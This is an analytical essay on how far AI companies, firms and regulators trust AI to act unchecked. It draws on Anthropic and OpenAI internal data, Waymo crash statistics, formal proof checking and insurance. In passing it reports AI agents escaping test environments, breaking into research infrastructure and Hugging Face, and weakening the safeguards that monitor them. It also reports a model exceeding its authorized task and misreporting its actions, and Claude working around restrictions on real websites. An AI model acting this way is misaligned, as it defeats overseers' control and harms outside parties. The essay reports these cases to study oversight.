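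But AI companies also gain from looking careful, because they want governments and large customers to trust them and because they face lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The companies also largely choose what outsiders learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The companies' actions are therefore better evidence than their statements, especially when those actions require them to give something up.

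### What engineers handed over in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Someone who used Claude for 59% of her work and fully delegated 20% would still supervise about two-thirds of the work she did with it. Some respondents may have counted tasks they still checked lightly as fully delegated, so the share that went completely unchecked was probably smaller.

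The staff handed over tasks that were self-contained, dull, low-stakes or easy to check, such as throwaway code for tracking down a bug. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing how the organization worked. One employee praised Claude for any job where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which fits the cost model's treatment of checking. Some staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand.

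Some of their reasons for doing the work themselves were unrelated to reliability, blame or bias. One engineer was less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. Another didn't use it for tasks that took under ten minutes. Explaining to Claude how a team's code worked could also take longer than writing the code.

Calibrated distrust best explains the rest. The engineers decided which tasks to give Claude based on how well it did them and how easily they could catch its mistakes, and they kept revising those decisions. In the six months before the study, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of the staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and building new features grew from 14% to 37%. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

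The comparison also shows how this kind of trust can go wrong. The engineer now takes whatever route the app suggests and trusts that it has compared the alternatives, but a driver who never checks won't notice when a route is slower. Some staff worried that they were losing the skills needed to supervise Claude. A security engineer described one of its proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognized the danger.

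### How far the line has moved

The engineers in that study were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and from Anthropic's own measurements. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares the two companies' results:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
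|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: AI research and development work that Claude "led" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. Its agents' success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

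These figures don't directly measure delegation. OpenAI recorded whether a person had to step in, but a researcher had chosen the task and could still inspect the result before using it. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the company's index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, and researchers give them no other work. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from about 30% to 47% because the researchers have become better at delegating, even though the agents haven't improved.

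Handing a task to an agent can be worthwhile even at a success rate of 46%. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a job that would take her three hours, and she needs 20 minutes to check the result. If she does the job herself whenever the agent fails, she spends just under two hours on average instead of three. But she has to be able to recognize a failure. If she used every result unchecked, more than half of them would be wrong or incomplete.

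OpenAI's researchers value coding agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best ones. Yet in interviews they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still says humans are "central to AI development". These positions are consistent, because researchers can value the agents this much and still not let them choose the experiments.

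### Choosing what to work on

By mid-2026, the main task Anthropic's staff kept for themselves was choosing goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude could already match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

In one Anthropic project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a team of Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. In Benk and Sokol's terms, people had turned a large-world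 problem into a small-world one before the agents started. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and the scoring rules alone could not have revealed that.

Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64%.

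This shows improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the test doesn't measure how often Claude would have spoiled a good choice. A model that always recommended changing course might do well on the test and ruin many sound projects.

The division of work between staff and AI may be shifting here too. OpenAI's interviewees said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would keep their own advantage in ideas. In little more than a year, the work staff kept for themselves had shrunk from design and strategy to setting goals and judging results. If their distrust is calibrated, we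 would expect them to hand over work gradually in this way.

### More work than anyone can check

As staff hand more work to AI, they have more to review. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the count does show how much there is to read. An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reviewing code would need six hours to read eight times as much at the same speed.

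At OpenAI, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Watching all of that work in real time would take a researcher more than a working week, so she has to judge the results without having seen most of the process.

Part of Anthropic's answer is an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. People had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is useful. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and it may do worse on code written by Claude if the writer and reviewer share blind spots.

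A mistake can also spread to work that depends on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work built on it. It revised 14 others the same day. Outsiders could help check the proofs because OpenAI had published them, but a flaw in an AI company's internal code may not get as much attention.

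Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data-processing pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer decides on the step that can do the most damage, but this protects the company only if she has time to examine the repair. If she only reads Claude's summary and clicks "yes", she is in the same position as the doctor who approves two hundred outputs an hour.

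### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

AI companies also ask their employees how close a model is to doing their jobs. Praising a model usually helps a company sell it, but if employees said the model could replace a researcher, the company would find it harder to argue that the model is safe to release.

METR (2026) criticized one such staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Experienced developers in an earlier METR study overestimated how much AI sped them up,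 so even honest and well-informed staff may answer such questions inaccurately.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, followed its staff survey with examples of the model falling short of the company's research scientists and engineers. These examples are more useful than the survey because outsiders can judge whether the failures are serious. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still placed the model well below the company's researchers and engineers.

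METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's summary wasn't entirely independent, because it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text before METR approved it.

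So AI companies' reluctance to hand over the whole job of research seems well founded. But the survey question is a poor guide to how much they have already delegated, since an AI that can't replace a researcher may still do much of her work. METR similarly criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. In its October assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

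### Who decides on a release

People still decide whether to release a model. Under the safety policies OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2025, OpenAI's leaders decided after an internal advisory group made a recommendation, and Anthropic's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. AI does a growing share of the testing (Claude rates other Claude models, for example), but neither policy let a model approve a release.

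Accountability, more than error rates, explains why AI companies keep release decisions in human hands. If a release goes badly, regulators and courts will want to know who approved it, and a more accurate model wouldn't change that. A model would also have a conflict of interest in certifying itself or a closely related model, and one that misleads its developers in tests can't be trusted to do it.

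OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of distrust. The company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model would go beyond what someone had asked for without checking back.

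The model may have been good at its work despite both problems, but a model that misreports its actions undermines the checks that make advice safer than delegation. In the cost model's original example, checking saves $650 per case because it catches 80% of the AI's errors. If misleading reports cut that share to 20%, checking saves only $50.

Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as when it shipped them to users. A company worried only about customers' lawsuits would have less reason to care about internal use. Fear of lawsuits may still have contributed to the decision, since OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble that summer. The decision also hurt OpenAI, though not enormously, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

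### Taking permissions back from agents

AI companies don't always delegate more to AI over time. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down a service it used for training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed paused for two weeks for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI added further restrictions in August.

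OpenAI's interruption of its own research is some of the best evidence that AI companies' caution reflects real distrust, because competitors stood to benefit and it came months before California sued. The company has also moved people to safety and alignment work. By its own estimate, the effort going into this work rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI linked the increase partly to another July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

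The restrictions didn't end the problem. In October OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. When a company relies on agents to maintain the systems that monitor agents, they can disable their own supervision, deliberately or not.

Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude usually did this by working around a restriction instead of stopping, and calls the impact minimal. Suspending access can be sensible even if such actions are rare, because the people who run those websites never agreed to take part in a test, one flaw can show up in thousands of runs at once, and an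 imitation website is good enough for many tests.

Distrust explains the suspension well, although embarrassment and possible legal trouble would also have pushed Anthropic toward it. The agents lost permission to act on outside systems but kept most of their work, and the share of research that Claude led had been growing quickly. In its September system card, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". As models improve, a company can therefore have reason to trust their skill more but their restraint less. If it distinguishes the two, it will give them more tasks while withdrawing some permissions.

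Anthropic takes the same attitude toward its interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable text. In a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This is probably the clearest case of calibrated distrust among the companies' choices, because the team built the tools and would gain from praising them, yet relies on them only as far as it thinks their record justifies.

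Leaders' calls for restraint are weaker evidence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing AI development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Both may well be sincere, but if a slowdown depends on competitors' agreement, neither company has to give anything up until the competitors agree. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have would be more informative, particularly if the evaluators could publish their findings.

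### Job applicants and weapons

Some rules against using AI aren't based on distrust of it. In early 2025 Anthropic asked job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications. That summer it replaced the rule with guidance that let applicants improve their own drafts with Claude but still expected them to do live interviews and most take-home tests without it. The company wanted to find out how well applicants could think and write, and it would have learned very little about that from an essay by Claude, however good. This reason becomes stronger as models improve, so Anthropic's decision to relax the rule isn't a sign of growing trust in AI.

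Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons depends on a claim about AI's reliability. Such weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, an extreme case of delegation. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding these weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote in a February statement that today's leading AI systems weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. He also accepted that the weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

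Taken at face value, this distrust is calibrated, because it is specific to one use and should fade as the technology improves. But that is hard to verify, because Amodei gave no error rate for the task and no level of reliability at which Anthropic would change its mind. He could reasonably reply that a mistaken attack can't be undone, so the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to remove the human. In response to Anthropic's refusal, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

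Evidence about reliability could settle only part of this dispute, because the decision to use a weapon belongs to the military. Anthropic was trying to stop the military from delegating to AI, whereas in every other case in this section the company was deciding what to delegate itself. The department could accept everything Amodei said about error rates and still argue that elected officials and their commanders should decide how much error is tolerable in war. Anthropic could accept that argument and still refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

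## What has been enough to justify handing over a decision

Many large companies let AI read but not act. In May 2026, the research arm of PYMNTS, a payments news site, surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (July 2026) reports that all of the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited AI agents to looking things up. No company surveyed let agents act entirely on their own.

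Every percentage in the industry breakdown is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 firms per group, so the 5% of retailers that let agents act with a person's approval were probably one company. PYMNTS is also unclear about whether the finding describes the access agents have or the access firms would allow. The July article says both that firms "limit" agents to look-up access and that they "would grant" only that, while PYMNTS's *AI Connects B2B Firms’ 3 Biggest Challenges* describes the access agents "currently receive". A firm that gave agents more access and regretted it could also give the same answer as one that never tried.

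Most of these firms expect to loosen the rule. For 85% of the wholesalers and 60% of the retailers, the main goal within five years is AI that acts under human oversight, while none named full autonomy. Attitudes can also change quickly. In earlier surveys by PYMNTS (2026), the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Three months is too short to build much of a track record, so fashion or a different set of respondents may explain part of the drop.

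A survey published in October seems to suggest the opposite. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article, reports that 32.8% of executives trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who don't manage anyone. Charter, a workplace research and media company, ran the survey in August with 5,002 US office workers who already used AI at work, including 503 executives. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) says the question was about judgment on work decisions.

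Charter asked about advice and PYMNTS asked about delegation, so their results are compatible. An executive can prefer a chatbot's view of next year's budget to her own and still sign the budget herself. An agent that can move money acts before she has seen anything, and it could expose private data or leave no record of who authorized a payment. Even in Charter's survey, only a third of executives said they trusted AI more than themselves. Peck adds that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI when a decision matters.

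Executives in Charter's research were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, told Batchelder that executives are almost certainly less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. His explanation is a guess, but it fits the model in which people rely on AI more when they face a smaller personal penalty for a mistake, whatever they believe about the AI.

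Surveys that ask vaguer questions find higher rates of delegation. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey, funded by the software company SAS, of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said agents play some decision-making role in their organizations, which could include an agent that only looks up prices and recommends a supplier.

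### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are a much clearer case of delegation. The car decides when to turn, brake and yield, and nobody on board approves any of it. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo publishes how often they crashed, whoever was at fault, beside an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its percentages:

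| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage records in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

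A company's account of its own safety needs outside confirmation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has provided some for Waymo. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so the 4% difference is almost meaningless.

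Critics also object that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is a better objection than the one about Austin. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver would want that comparison. Still, the careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match Waymo's injury rate.

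Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from several driverless operators and found that the car was empty in about half of the crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries therefore comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Empty seats explain much less of the drop in airbag deployments, which depend mainly on how hard the vehicles hit.

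The record also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts pointed to Waymo's reliance on pre-mapped urban streets, and the human comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its recent trouble. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, in a separate defect, for not staying stopped for police hand signals.

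A software fix doesn't always work either. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025 so that they would stop for school buses. A year later the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into the fix, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after that date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo had reported no collisions in its original recall. Cars can reduce injuries by 82% and still make a mistake that almost any licensed driver would avoid, and parents waiting at a bus stop may reasonably care more about that mistake.

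When a Waymo robotaxi hits someone, there is no driver to sue, so the claim goes to the company and its insurers. Passengers don't supervise the car, so they can't be made to take the blame for its failures. Delegation works here in large part because the company that chose to remove the driver also pays when that goes wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Accepting a robotaxi means trusting its record, but a mathematician can accept a proof from an AI with no record if the AI writes it in a language that a *proof checker* can read.

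In Lean, the best known of these languages, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement. The AI then supplies a proof made of small logical steps. A short program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October would leave a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel would reject the proof.

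In the cost model, this means that checking costs almost nothing and catches nearly all errors, so the AI's own error rate hardly matters. If each attempt costs $5 and one in 100 succeeds, a correct proof costs $500 on average, and nobody relies on the failed attempts because the check rejects them.

Mathematicians already wanted this kind of certainty before AI could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The referees said they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales and his colleagues spent more than a decade rewriting the proof so that software could check it, and finished in 2014.

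The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its payment software never takes an account below zero, and someone writes the statement using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These can't be negative, so Lean defines 30 − 50 as 0. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that the balance never drops below zero. But the bank's real software uses ordinary arithmetic, so a $50 payment from an account holding $30 leaves the customer at −$20.

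A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and check which axioms the proof assumes. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof, though for a theorem in a new area the definitions can fill many pages. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, people translated them into Lean by hand. Current AI can do much of that translation, but the checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended one, so someone who doesn't read it is trusting the AI to have got it right.

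Most professional decisions have no formal statement to prove. Nobody can write "this is the right treatment for this patient" in Lean, and people don't even agree on what such a statement would say. Formal proof suits mathematics and some software, but elsewhere people have to rely on track records.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an AI handles *n* independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because an AI with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

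| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The third row is the point in the original cost example where a $150 check stops being worthwhile. At that point, a principal would need about 1,600 error-free cases before she could drop the check with much confidence, and any errors would raise that number.

Even if the AI had made no errors on the 250 patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, its true error rate could still have been as high as 1.2%, or 240 patients in every 20,000. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients is also little more than one per drug. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) describes a stricter plan with 250 reviews for each category of medication, so that a perfect score would limit the likely error rate to 1.2% in each category. In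 the same article, John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. He is right, but the same is true of doctors' error rates, so whether 1.2% is alarming depends on how it compares with theirs.

The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, 300 apparently clean cases put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.25% instead of 1%.

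A similar calculation works for Waymo, which has had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. With three events, the upper bound is about 7.75/*n*, or 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Death rates are much harder to compare because deaths are so rare. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without any death to show with the same confidence that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

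These bounds describe the AI that produced the record, and companies keep replacing it. Jang applies this point to insurance in a second paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), arguing that the population of human drivers changes slowly, while each software release changes the risk all at once. If an old model handled 3,000 cases without error and its replacement has handled 300, the strict bound for the replacement is 1%, not 0.1%. The old record is still useful evidence if the models are similar, but how much weight to give it is a matter of judgment.

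The cases can also change. Suppose an AI gets 0.05% of routine cases wrong and 5% of difficult ones. If 1% of its cases are difficult, its overall error rate is about 0.1%. If a hospital responds to that low rate by sending it more difficult cases, until they make up 20% of the total, the overall rate will rise to about 1%, although the AI hasn't changed. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways is a change of this kind, as is entering a new city. Jang analyzed 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, and calculated that an estimate for any one city should give that city's own record a weight of only 12–46%, with the rest coming from the other cities.

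Finally, the cases may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean cases come from 30 clinics with 100 cases each, and cases within a clinic tend to go right or wrong together because the patients and paperwork are alike. If the correlation within a clinic is 0.1, a standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent cases. The bound is then about 1.1%, eleven times the bound for 3,000 independent cases.

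### What insurers will cover

Unlike the company selling an AI or an executive answering a survey, an insurer loses money if it underestimates the AI's error rate, so insurance is a useful test of whether anyone outside the company believes its figures.

A premium covers the insurer's expected losses, its expenses and profit, and something extra for uncertainty. For the AI that errs in 1% of cases, at a cost of $100,000 per error, expected losses are $1,000 per case, so an insurer with $300 of expenses and profit might offer full cover for $1,300. If it asks $5,000, it either thinks the AI is several times worse than advertised or is unsure how reliable it is. A principal can find out which by sharing more data and seeing whether the price falls.

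Insurers that exclude AI may be more worried about many errors happening at once than about the average error rate. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. But since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies against AI that performs worse than promised. An insurer can have good reason to exclude an AI that rarely errs, because insurers make money by pooling losses that happen separately. If one flawed update harms patients in 500 hospitals at once, the insurer can't rely on premiums from some of those hospitals to pay for losses at the others.

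Driverless cars have started to produce the evidence insurers want. Jang cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which other people made nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against the company. The study reports reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in injury claims, which imply about 100 claims for human drivers over the same distance. The insurers' trade association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). That seems fair, since two injury claims are too few to set a price. But insurers can take part before the evidence is certain. As it prepares to launch in London and Munich, Waymo has brought in Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims.

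A malpractice policy is evidence that a company's AI is safe only to the extent that the company is liable for the harm the AI causes. If the cap on damages in Doctronic's original terms of service had held up in court, an insurer could have charged very little for the company's malpractice policy even if its AI were dangerous.

### Conditions for delegation

In the cost model, unchecked AI is better than a person alone when a + eA(L + KA) is less than h + eH(L + KH). It is better than checked AI when checking costs more than the losses it would prevent, which is when v > d × eA × (L + KA). Before delegating, a principal therefore needs to know both error rates, how large a loss could get, what it costs to catch or undo a mistake, and who will pay for a mistake. She also needs a way to notice when any of these change.

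| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's measured error rate is no worse than a person's | Waymo on city streets | Utah's renewals, because nobody has measured how often doctors err on them |
| The worst case is bounded | A robotaxi crash, which harms the people nearby | OpenAI's test agents, which broke into another company's systems |
| Someone can cheaply check or reverse the result | A formal proof | A legal brief that may be missing a precedent |
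| Someone can and must pay for mistakes | Waymo and its insurers | Doctronic's original terms of service |
| Release is gradual, with monitoring | Waymo in Houston | Utah's new pilots, approved before the first one's evaluation was public |

Waymo usually carries its own employees first and the public later. In Houston, it then served more than 100,000 people from a waiting list between February and August before opening to everyone. The recalls are part of the same process. Waymo's cars driving into construction zones reflects badly on the company, but it and the regulator found out, and an update can reach every car. Monitoring also showed that the school-bus fix might not have worked, which Waymo might never have learned if it had simply trusted the update.

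The conditions can partly substitute for each other. Nobody can check a robotaxi's turn before it happens or reverse a collision, so the case for robotaxis rests on an error rate far below that of human drivers. A proof-writing AI can be acceptable even if it is wrong nearly all the time, because its proofs take little effort to check. A limit on the worst outcome is harder to replace, because a clean record over a few thousand cases can't rule out a rare disaster. This is a good reason for companies to let agents only look up information at first, and then let them make small, reversible changes, such as refunds up to a fixed amount.

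These conditions concern performance and its consequences. A judge could meet all five and still have no right to let an AI decide a prison sentence, because her authority to impose one doesn't come from accuracy.

The main objection to such conditions is that waiting for proof also leads to deaths and lost money. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until someone proved them safe, most of those crashes would have happened, and no one could have proved the cars safe, because the proof comes from driving them on the road.

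The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a gradual release. Suppose a city thinks a new driverless system is equally likely to have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers or twice as many. Letting it replace 100 million miles of human driving immediately would cause about 38 extra injury crashes on average. A one-million-mile trial would cause less than one extra crash on average. It would usually be enough to tell which system the city has, because the good one would have about one injury crash and the bad one about eight. If the city then expanded only the good system, it would avoid about 150 crashes on average over the next 100 million miles. Refusing the trial would give up that reduction to avoid less than one extra crash on average.

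Evidence costs even less where a person can check the AI's work. In the original example, a case costs $355 when a person checks the AI's work and $2,500 when the professional works alone, so a firm that checks 1,600 cases to learn the AI's error rate saves about $3.4 million on those cases. The firm has little excuse for delegating without a record of the AI's errors or for refusing to collect one.
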